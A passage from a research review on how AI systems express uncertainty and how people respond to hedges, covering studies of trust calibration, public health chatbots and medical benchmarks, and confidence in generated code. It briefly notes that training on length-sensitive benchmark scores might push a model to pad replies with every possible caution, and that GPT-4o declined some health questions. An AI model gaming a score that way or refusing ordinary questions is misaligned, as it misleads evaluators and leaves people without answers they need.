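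Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges that matched the model's confidence by filtering the ratings they had already collected. They kept a rating only if the wording the participant saw matched the model's token probability, so "I am not sure" remained only where the probability was low. In this filtered set, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant had used a model that hedged this way for all 40 questions, so the result doesn't show how people would respond once they had noticed the pattern.

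In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and these did not become more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The questions came from subjects such as physics and medicine, in which most participants had no training. They could learn from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one.

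In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the web. Hedges can improve decisions only when the reader can find the answer another way or safely leave the question open.

### What a false alarm costs

The random hedges in the medical experiment were as likely to fall on right answers as on wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) varied how reliably the hedges marked wrong answers. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants took the role of the person giving instructions, who could not see the board. After each move, they read the AI's message and decided whether to accept the placement. GPT-4.1 had picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time.

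| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With a description and ideal hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With a description and the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, which often just repeated the instruction, people accepted right and wrong placements at the same rate. Describing the piece added only about five words but cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points. The AI sounded as confident as before, so the improvement came from giving people a description to compare with their own instruction. The longer explanations in the question-answering experiment did not have this benefit, probably because most readers didn't know enough to check them.

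The researchers, who knew which placements were wrong, chose where to add the ideal hedges. They hedged 36 wrong placements, about half of the total, and no right ones. On those 36, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. For the model's own hedges, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the model spread its answer over many pieces. This rule hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedges were correct.

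Hedges made at random would have been correct nearly that often, because 64% of all placements were wrong. GPT-4.1's confidence in the piece it chose had an AUROC of 0.50 on these turns, no better than chance. One reason may be that it often mistook one piece for another without becoming less sure. In a separate test, Poelitz and colleagues replaced distinct pieces on the board with similar ones. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty hardly changed, because they were almost as confident in a lookalike as in the right piece.

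False alarms, where the model hedged on a correct placement, reduced acceptance from 87% to 49%. Hedging on a wrong placement reduced it less, from 57% to 41%. People could probably see from the description that the correct piece was right, but the hedge led some of them to reject it.

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a hedge must be to help. Let π be the share of hedged answers that are wrong, G the amount by which a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers, and L the amount by which it lowers acceptance of right ones. If accepting a wrong answer costs as much as rejecting a right one, hedging helps on average when

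$$\pi G > (1-\pi)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For the model's own hedges, L was 0.37 and G was about 0.16, so the threshold is

$$\frac{0.37}{0.37+0.16} \approx 0.70$$

At 69%, the hedges caught some errors but lost about as many correct placements. If accepting a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, G would count five times as much. The threshold would then fall to about 32%, and more false alarms would be acceptable.

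The estimate is rough because it depends on only 13 false alarms and leaves out the answers without hedges. People accepted 62% of the errors that the model failed to hedge, compared with 56% when they saw only descriptions, perhaps because the absence of a hedge reassured them. This difference could be due to chance, and so could the overall difference between the group that saw the model's own hedges and the group that saw only descriptions. The paper's conclusion that such hedges can do more harm than good therefore needs a larger test. The evidence is clearer that the model's hedges were much less useful than the ideal ones.

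The threshold was much lower in the medical experiment. There, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the system was right. The same formula gives

$$\frac{3.0}{3.0+8.4} \approx 0.26$$

so hedging would pay even if only about a quarter of the hedged answers were wrong. For impersonal hedges the threshold was 43%. A likely reason why false alarms cost less there is that people who doubted a right answer could look it up and return to it, whereas participants in the puzzle study had no way to check.

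A low threshold matters because even a good signal produces many false alarms when most answers are right. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and hedges 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. This would require an AUROC of roughly 0.83, near the top of the usual range for factual questions. The model would hedge 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only 28% of its hedges would be on errors. That is just enough for readers who can look things up, if the medical figures are a guide, but far too low for people in the puzzle players' position. As models become more accurate, they need better signals to keep the same share of their hedges on errors.

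### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Chatbots seem to make people much less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in all. Participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some also had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers used because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

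In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for leaving a question unanswered.

| Experiment | Money at stake | No answer, without AI | No answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (replication) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
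| 4 (AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people working alone got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 on average. People with access to the AI got 10% right, but their average confidence was 76. The AI group must therefore have missed some questions they could have answered correctly by themselves.

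The payments matched Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule at a threshold of 50%, so answering earned money on average only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. People with access to the AI answered 98% of the questions, got 17% right and lost about 6 cents a question. People without it lost about 1 cent. Paying participants made them ask the AI slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and improved their accuracy, but it hardly increased how often they said "I don't know".

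Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so they can show that people stop admitting ignorance even when the advice does not justify it. If the AI had been reliable, leaving fewer blanks would have been a sensible response to good information. But the participants had no way of knowing that the advice was bad. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia might reasonably trust one here, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got five of the six questions right. The experiments show that people readily accept an AI's answer, but not that doing so is foolish across the questions they normally ask.

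The drop in accuracy also depends on the design. The researchers selected questions that the model would get wrong, so the drop is not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead people. The experiments also did not test whether a hedge would help. As IBM Think notes in its account of the study, the researchers did not try uncertainty labels, source links or other safeguards.

People in the medical experiment searched the web much less when they had AI answers, and hedges may have reversed only part of that drop. People without AI searched for 93% of the questions, while those who saw unhedged AI answers searched for 19%. In the group that saw first-person hedges, participants searched for 34% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23% of those without one.

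### Whether people prefer confident answers

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid hedges if users dislike them. As described earlier, the ratings that developers use to train models are higher for plain statements, and first-person hedges made people less willing to use the medical search engine. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". The search engine study is the most direct evidence that users dislike hedges, but it is limited. Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's willingness to use the system, and it hedged half of its answers at random, so people had good reason to find the hedges unhelpful. In a study of music recommendations that Kim and colleagues cite, accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most.

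A first impression can also change once people find out how often a system is right. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted a system's answers more than its stated confidence did. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied this learning in more detail. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence as a percentage, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the percentage was the only clue. After each of the 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

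| How the AI stated its confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. The researchers describe this learning with an equation that converts the AI's stated confidence c into the probability v that a person gives to its being right:

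$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. With b = 0 and w = 1, a person takes every percentage at face value. The fitted model suggests that participants started with b at about 0.6, so they treated an AI that stated 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right. After each round, both values shift in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. An unexpected error at high stated confidence lowers both, so the person gives less weight to the next claim of high confidence.

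Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people never got far above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Many of them learned to ignore the percentages without learning to read them backwards.

So people can correct for an AI that is always overconfident, much as an engineer can rescale its scores. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1.0 under the paper's settings, whereas the signals in real models overlap much more. Its percentages kept the same meaning throughout, while a chatbot's "probably" can mean different things in history and arithmetic. Participants also got immediate feedback, but someone who asks a chatbot when a railway station opened may never find out whether the date was right.

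Companies therefore have the strongest commercial reason to make a model hedge when users discover errors quickly, because those users lose trust in an overconfident system. If users rarely discover errors, a confident model can keep a reputation it hasn't earned. Neither experiment let people choose between a model that hedges and one that doesn't over weeks of use. The experiments typically lasted about 20 minutes for the medical questions and 9 minutes for the dots.

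People don't always become more discerning as they use an AI for longer. MIT News describes research in which a fifth of participants gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. Roughly a quarter of all participants felt they were getting better at the task while their performance was getting worse.

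## Public health advice

In the past year, 32% of American adults turned to a chatbot for health information, according to a poll by the health policy research group KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Most wanted a quick answer, though some, particularly younger adults, had trouble affording or reaching a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, adds that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about laboratory results. Nearly all of these users find the information helpful, but they could find a wrong answer just as helpful if it is confidently worded.

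Health agencies also use large language models to process large amounts of text. *Large Language Models at Population Scale* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, covers 192 papers, more than half of them on disease monitoring or health communication. In the systems it covers, models extract outbreak reports from news and social media, and draft vaccine messages and replies to misinformation.

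How well models do this work depends heavily on the task. Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) tested eleven open models on 16 tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*. They did the study at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the government body that deals with infectious disease and other hazards. They used an F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or reports false ones. Every model scored above 80% at finding restaurant reviews that mentioned a possible stomach illness, but none reached 60% at sorting contacts between people by type, a task that used invented answers in the style of questionnaires from the mpox outbreak.

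An agency can plan for cases where a model's answer is uncertain. In one task, models had to work out a person's country of birth from a doctor's registration form and could answer "unknown". Staff can then check the forms marked "unknown". But a member of the public who gets an uncertain answer has to decide alone what to do about it.

### What is particular to health questions

Most people who ask about a symptom or a vaccine can't judge the answer, and many don't try to check it. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of these users cross-checked what they read, and about 48% followed the advice. Both figures were lower than for search engines and health websites.

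A newer survey suggests that confident wording discourages people from checking AI health advice. Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?* reports that 63% of AI users had followed its health advice without first confirming it with a professional. Half of those who use AI for health would accept a clear or reassuring answer without question. The survey covered 2,000 Americans, half of them millennial parents, and was paid for by a company that sells online medical consultations, so the exact percentages are best read with some caution.

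A language model's mistakes can also spread further than a doctor's. *Large Language Models at Population Scale* contrasts a clinical error, which may affect one patient, with a false epidemic alert, which can affect a whole population. A public chatbot carries both risks because it advises each person privately, but the same model answers everyone. If it confidently gives the wrong isolation period during an outbreak, thousands of people may get the same wrong answer.

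This is more serious with official chatbots, since readers have extra reason to trust a government source. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a doctor, describes putting 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects to the US government's chatbot, which got some right and some wrong.

### The model's doubt and scientific doubt

The right wording depends on whether a model is unsure of something that scientists have settled or sure that scientists disagree.

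| | The model's answers agree | The model's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is settled | "Vaccines do not cause autism." | "I am not sure of the interval between doses. The official schedule gives it." |
| Evidence is unsettled | "Studies disagree about how artificial sweeteners affect weight." | "Researchers are still studying how this new virus spreads, and my information may be out of date." |

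Hedging on a settled question can mislead people. A parent who reads "It is not clear whether vaccines cause autism" might delay a vaccination because of it. The reply about the interval between doses avoids this problem because it makes clear that the missing information exists and where to find it.

If an answer overstates the evidence and says that sweeteners definitely cause weight gain, a reader may change their diet for no good reason. If the advice later changes, they may also trust the next announcement less, even if it has strong evidence behind it. Public health bodies often have to give firm instructions before the evidence is complete, so a good answer can state the instruction plainly and say what is still uncertain, as in "The current advice is to isolate for five days, although researchers don't yet know how long people stay infectious."

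*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated audit for overclaiming. An AI auditor looks for subjects, such as seed oils or fasting, on which a model presents disputed claims as fact, and a program checks each reply against a list of hedges. This check is crude. A reply that says "studies disagree" reports a dispute accurately but might contain no phrase on the list, while an overconfident reply would pass if it used "perhaps" in an unrelated sentence.

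Doctors also disagree about individual cases. *AcuityBench* (2026) compares models' and physicians' judgements of how urgently a patient needs care, and includes 217 ambiguous cases. On these, the physicians' agreement was barely better than chance, yet every model's judgements were more concentrated than theirs. The models' answers would have to move by an average of 0.8 to nearly 1 level of urgency to match the physicians' spread. Part of this difference may come from the method, which used only the most common of five answers from each model and so removed some of its variation. Still, a patient who gets one firm recommendation in such a case cannot tell from it that doctors might disagree.

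### How well models know official guidance

The UKHSA has also tested models on the British government's advice. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes PubHealthBench, a test of 8,090 multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from 687 guidance documents. Each question has one right answer and six wrong ones. Experts reviewed about a tenth of the questions and judged roughly 5.5% of those to be ambiguous or invalid. The researchers also had models answer the reviewed questions without seeing the options, and a judge model compared their answers with the official text. None of the 24 models could search the web.

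| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers | Written answers, guidance for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 61% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% | 38% |

People without public health training scored 88% on the multiple-choice questions when they could use a search engine for about two minutes per question. The best models scored higher, but the questions listed seven possible answers, and people who ask a chatbot about food poisoning don't provide such a list. Without the options, GPT-4.5's score fell by 33 points and the small Llama model's by 62. Most of the wrong answers omitted or contradicted the guidance, and o1's mistakes often concerned the timing of an intervention. Models did best on advice for the general public.

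GPT-4o was right on 92% of the multiple-choice questions it answered but only 81% of all of them, so it must have declined to answer about 12%. The researchers counted those refusals as errors, so the overall score can hide a model's caution. GPT-4o may have refused for reasons other than doubt, but someone who gets no answer about a vaccine is in a different position from someone who gets a wrong one.

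The test offers less evidence about how well models handle changing guidance. About 31% of the multiple-choice questions came from documents that the government had at least partly updated in 2024, after the training data for many of the models ended. But the questions may not have covered the updated passages, so the high scores don't necessarily mean that models cope well with updates. A better test would use only questions whose correct answers had changed.

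The models in the study are now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models, most of them newer, on 30 medical tests. PubHealthBench was the easiest of the tests whose answers can be checked automatically, and the average score on it was 83%. HealthBench, which grades free conversation, was among the hardest of the open-ended tests.

### Whether models respond well under uncertainty

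HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote criteria for each conversation, and one of the test's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. A reply's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

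For a question about a rash, the physicians might award 6 points for asking how long the patient has had it and 4 for describing the signs of an emergency, and deduct 5 for an unjustified diagnosis. A reply that described the emergency signs and made the diagnosis, but didn't ask about duration, would score (4 − 5)/10 = −0.1, where 10 is the maximum number of points.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. Models were also unreliable at asking for missing information. The average score is a poor guide for someone with chest pain, because the one reply they get may be among the worst.

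Newer models still fail to meet many criteria. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers 610 mental health conversations, eight recent models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 0.57 and 0.63. On the 119 hardest conversations, they scored between 0.31 and 0.42. These totals combine accuracy, completeness, tone and other qualities, so they don't measure how well the models handled uncertainty.

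Length can also distort the results, because a long reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusts for this. Its own model ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench's hard questions before the adjustment, but below both afterward. Training a model for the unadjusted score might teach it to add every possible caution. *MDIA* (2026) warns that such tests can't replace trials with patients, and that a company has a conflict of interest when it both sells models and provides the benchmark.

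A more direct test of doubt is whether a model notices that it can't answer a question. In 2025, Griot and colleagues used the question set MetaMedQA to argue that models lack the awareness of their own limits that medical reasoning needs. The preprint *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeats the test on 1,373 questions with a small older model and a much stronger recent one. Some questions didn't include the right answer among the options, and others had no known answer.

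| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Noticed that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised an unanswerable question | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was much better on every measure, so Griot and colleagues' conclusion describes the strongest models less well than it did. But GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average stated confidence in its wrong answers was high. Its low calibration error doesn't reveal either fault. People leave out their age, their medicines or how long they have been ill, so questions without a single right answer may be more common in practice than in an exam.

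Language models also seem to judge their own certainty poorly in public health. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 exam questions in each of 20 specialties and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100. "Social and Preventive Medicine", the closest specialty to public health, had the highest calibration error, 0.141, compared with 0.041 for skin conditions, the lowest. It also had the lowest accuracy, and the models were systematically overconfident in it.

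The cause might be ambiguous questions or a lack of training data, and the researchers didn't control for difficulty. They also claim that a calibration error of 0.10 means at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong. That doesn't follow, because a model that states 60% confidence and is right half the time has the same error without claiming to be certain. The safer conclusion is that a developer shouldn't rely on a model's average calibration across all of medicine when deciding how it should answer questions about prevention.

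Token probabilities can also be a better guide than stated confidence to whether a model has answered a medical question correctly. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 stated confidence above 80 out of 100 whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were high more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

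### When members of the public use the models

None of these tests included the people who ask for advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants either talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

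Information was lost at each stage. When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%. Participants who used a model included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher for people without a model. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the groups did not differ significantly.

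The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal. Like the person asking about the railway station, each participant saw only one reply.

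Participants might have chosen better among the models' suggestions if the models had made clear which conditions were likely and which were remote. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The study didn't test whether clearer statements of confidence would have helped, and such statements couldn't have supplied the symptoms that users left out.

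All three models are from 2024. Newer ones know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle, since the models already identified conditions well when given the whole scenario. A newer model that asked better questions could make a real difference, but only a new trial with people could show whether it did, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people would do. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that, in a 2026 study of 21 models, the models' reasoning was still limited in initial diagnosis, and the researchers advised against relying on them without a professional.

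### An example with 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people each ask a public service's chatbot a health question, and 90% of the answers are correct. Suppose also that the chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct answers | 9,000 | 81,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 15,000 | 85,000 | 100,000 |

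These hedges correspond to an AUROC of 0.75, well within the usual range for factual questions. They are useful to readers because 40% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with only 4.7% of the others. But 4,000 people still get a wrong answer with no warning, and 9,000 get a correct answer with an unnecessary hedge.

The effect of hedges depends on how many people check the official guidance. If everyone who sees a hedge checks, they make 15,000 checks and find 6,000 errors. If only 19% check, as in Yun and Bickmore's survey, they find 1,140 errors, and 8,860 people are left with a wrong answer. Hedging correct answers can also do harm. If all 9,000 hedged correct answers recommended a vaccine, and 5% of the readers put it off because of the hedge, 450 people would go unprotected for longer.

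As noted earlier, hedges of the same quality fall on errors less often as a model becomes more accurate. When a share e of all answers is wrong, the share of hedges on wrong answers is

$$\frac{0.6e}{0.6e + 0.1(1-e)}$$

The share of hedged answers that are wrong is 40% when one answer in ten is wrong overall, but only 11% when one in fifty is. By the 26% threshold from the medical search experiment, these hedges would stop being worthwhile if the overall error rate fell below about 5.5%. The threshold would be lower for a question about chest pain, where false reassurance is especially dangerous.

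The totals also don't show how many people received the same error. The 4,000 unhedged errors might be spread over thousands of unrelated questions, or they might all be the same outdated advice about one outbreak. The second case is more dangerous for infection control but easier to prevent, because an agency could check the chatbot's answers to the most common questions against current guidance every day.

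### Ways to reduce the doubt

A chatbot that can look up current guidance can often give the relevant advice, with its date, country and a link, rather than only hedge. This works well for questions such as vaccine schedules and isolation periods, which have official answers that may have changed. It works less well for symptoms, because the reader still has to work out which advice applies. Bean and colleagues chose their three models partly to include one that searches the internet, and participants with that model did no better than the rest.

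When the doubt comes from missing details, the chatbot should ask for them. For a severe headache, asking "Do you have a stiff neck, or does light hurt your eyes?" is more useful than saying "I am not sure what is causing this", because the answer can change the advice. Many people don't realise how much the details matter. In the survey for the online medical company, 78% didn't know that the wording of a question affects the answer, and 59% had found that the information didn't fully apply to their situation. But a worried person may give up at each extra question, so the chatbot should give any emergency advice before asking.

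Referring someone to a clinician makes sense when the answer depends on an examination or a test. A routine "please consult a doctor" is much less useful. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a generic referral only 2 points out of 5 for handling uncertainty. A reply gets 3 if it identifies the source of the doubt, such as a condition that only a chest X-ray could rule out. To get 5, it must distinguish what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, and suggest a proportionate next step where one is relevant.

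Specific advice is especially important for people who use a chatbot because they can't easily see a doctor. Telling them to "see a doctor" may be no help, while "go to an emergency department tonight if the pain spreads to your arm" tells them when the expense and trouble are justified. Participants in the Oxford-led study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a model, so vague referrals are unlikely to correct the most dangerous mistakes. Sending everyone to a doctor would avoid some of those mistakes, but it would also fill waiting rooms with people who could safely stay at home.

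### What regulators and health bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight for high-risk AI systems, as Boie and colleagues note. This safeguard is separate from having a system state its doubt. A company could have clinicians review a system's output while the replies remained overconfident, or it could add accurate hedges to replies that no clinician reviewed. The Act may also apply different rules to a hospital's diagnostic software than to a general chatbot that people ask about a rash.

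The UKHSA's evaluation concludes that models may need additional safeguards or tools when they write free-form answers, but this research finding doesn't bind developers. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a diverse group of real users before any public release in healthcare. Neither specifies how a chatbot should word its uncertainty. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to receive plain answers, hedged answers or answers that begin with questions about their symptoms. It would then count how many people sought care when they needed it and how many stayed at home when they didn't.

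## Programming assistance

Generated code is easier to check than health advice because a programmer can often run it and see whether it works. A test is a short program that calls the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A developer with a good test has little need for a model's assurance that the code should work. But tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, also change many files at a time, and people may read only the summary the agent writes at the end.

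### What a passing test shows

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that adds a late fee to an invoice "after 30 days". The assistant writes the condition `days > 30`, and the function passes tests with invoices of 10 and 45 days. It would also pass with `days >= 30`, which charges the fee a day earlier. Only a test at exactly 30 days distinguishes the two versions, and to write that test, someone must first decide whether the fee applies on day 30.

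How far a pass should raise the developer's confidence depends on how many wrong programs would pass too. If a share r of programs is right, all the right ones pass, and a share m of the wrong ones slip through, then

$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,m}$$

A program that has a 35% chance of being correct before testing has a 57% chance after passing tests that let through 40% of wrong programs, and an 84% chance if the tests let through only 10%. If every wrong program passes, the chance stays at 35%. These figures assume that every correct program passes.

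Tests that a developer writes with the same assistant can come close to that last case. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people with training in software requirements write short Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. Each participant wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the code passed them before submitting it. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each program, and only one of the 72 passed them all.

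The researchers deliberately left details out of the tasks. One task asked for meeting times within "typical working hours" without specifying the hours. The hidden tests relied partly on rules the researchers considered plausible, so some failures reflect a different reading of the task rather than a programming mistake. The same problem occurs in ordinary work, where the person who wants late fees may have a firm view about how to treat day 30 but never mention it.

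When tests exist, software can also keep generating programs until one passes. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave four open models up to 50 attempts at each of 378 short Python tasks. Most of the benefit came in the early attempts, and each model left between about 45 and 90 tasks unsolved. More attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass weak tests. If a set of tests passes 10% of wrong programs, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent wrong programs will pass.

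Security flaws are especially easy to miss because ordinary tests check how a program handles normal input, not what an attacker might send. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) ran both functional tests and simulated attacks on code that three models wrote for 100 Python tasks. Their figures imply that, among programs that passed the functional tests, an attack succeeded against about 61% of those written by GPT-4o-mini, 69% by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56% by Qwen3-Coder-Next. These are small or older models, and the researchers chose tasks prone to vulnerabilities, so attacks should succeed less often against everyday code.

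### Where in a program the doubt lies

Token probabilities are available before anyone writes a test, but their average can hide uncertainty about the one choice that matters, because most of a program is routine text that any competent model can predict. Suppose the late-fee function has 200 tokens. The model gives 199 of them a probability of 0.99 and gives `>` only 0.6, because `>=` was also plausible. The average is 0.988. It would have been 0.990 if `>` had also had a probability of 0.99.

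Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore compared average confidence with confidence in the least certain 10% of tokens. They tested four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three sets of Python tasks. The tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are to write short functions, while those in BigCodeBench have more complex instructions and use software libraries more. The table gives some of the results.

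| Model and tasks | All tokens: right programs | All tokens: wrong programs | Least certain 10%: right programs | Least certain 10%: wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| QwenCoder, BigCodeBench | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.455 | 0.574 |

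On HumanEval+, the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect programs was slightly wider when measured on the least certain tokens than when averaged over all tokens. On BigCodeBench, two of the models were more confident in their incorrect programs by either measure. Among the tenth of programs with the highest average confidence, none from CodeLlama or QwenCoder passed, although a random tenth would have contained seven to nine that did. Selecting programs the same way on MBPP+ raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%.

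The researchers tried 17 measures on finished programs, including disagreement between repeated attempts. The best AUROC for any combination of model and tasks was between 0.60 and 0.70, below most of the values for factual questions. Rescaling the scores made them much better calibrated, but hardly more informative than giving every program the model's overall pass rate. These results don't show how larger commercial models behave.

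The least likely token in a revision can be more informative than the least likely tenth of its tokens. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the probability of that single token because one wrong symbol can spoil an entire fix. They tested 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on bug fixes, security fixes and edits that responded to a reviewer's comments.

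On bug fixes, scores based on the least likely token separated right from wrong revisions much more widely than scores based on average probability. The difference was clearest after Lin and colleagues fitted a standard correction to earlier answers. With average probabilities, all of CodeLlama-70B's corrected scores fell into one of the scale's ten bands, so they couldn't help a developer choose which fixes to review. Scores based on the least likely token covered eight bands, with a calibration error of 0.04. The researchers also fitted separate corrections to clusters of similar examples, which helped most with reviewers' comments.

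On the reviewed edits, average token probabilities ranked revisions better than the probability of the least likely token did. Lin and colleagues suggest that low probabilities there, as in prose, could mean that several wordings were acceptable. This may also explain some of the success of the least-likely-token measure elsewhere, because they mostly judged revisions by their similarity to a reference answer, so a working fix with different wording could count as wrong. On security fixes, the rank correlation between the least likely token's probability and correctness was 0.08 to 0.31 when they measured progress towards the reference text, and 0.00 to 0.18 when an automatic checker decided whether the problem had gone.

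### Stated confidence in security

Siddiq and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate request, how likely its code was to be secure. The estimates were far too high, but the error fell when the researchers first discarded code that failed its functional tests.

| Model | Calibration error, all code | Calibration error, working code | Code discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 | 64% |
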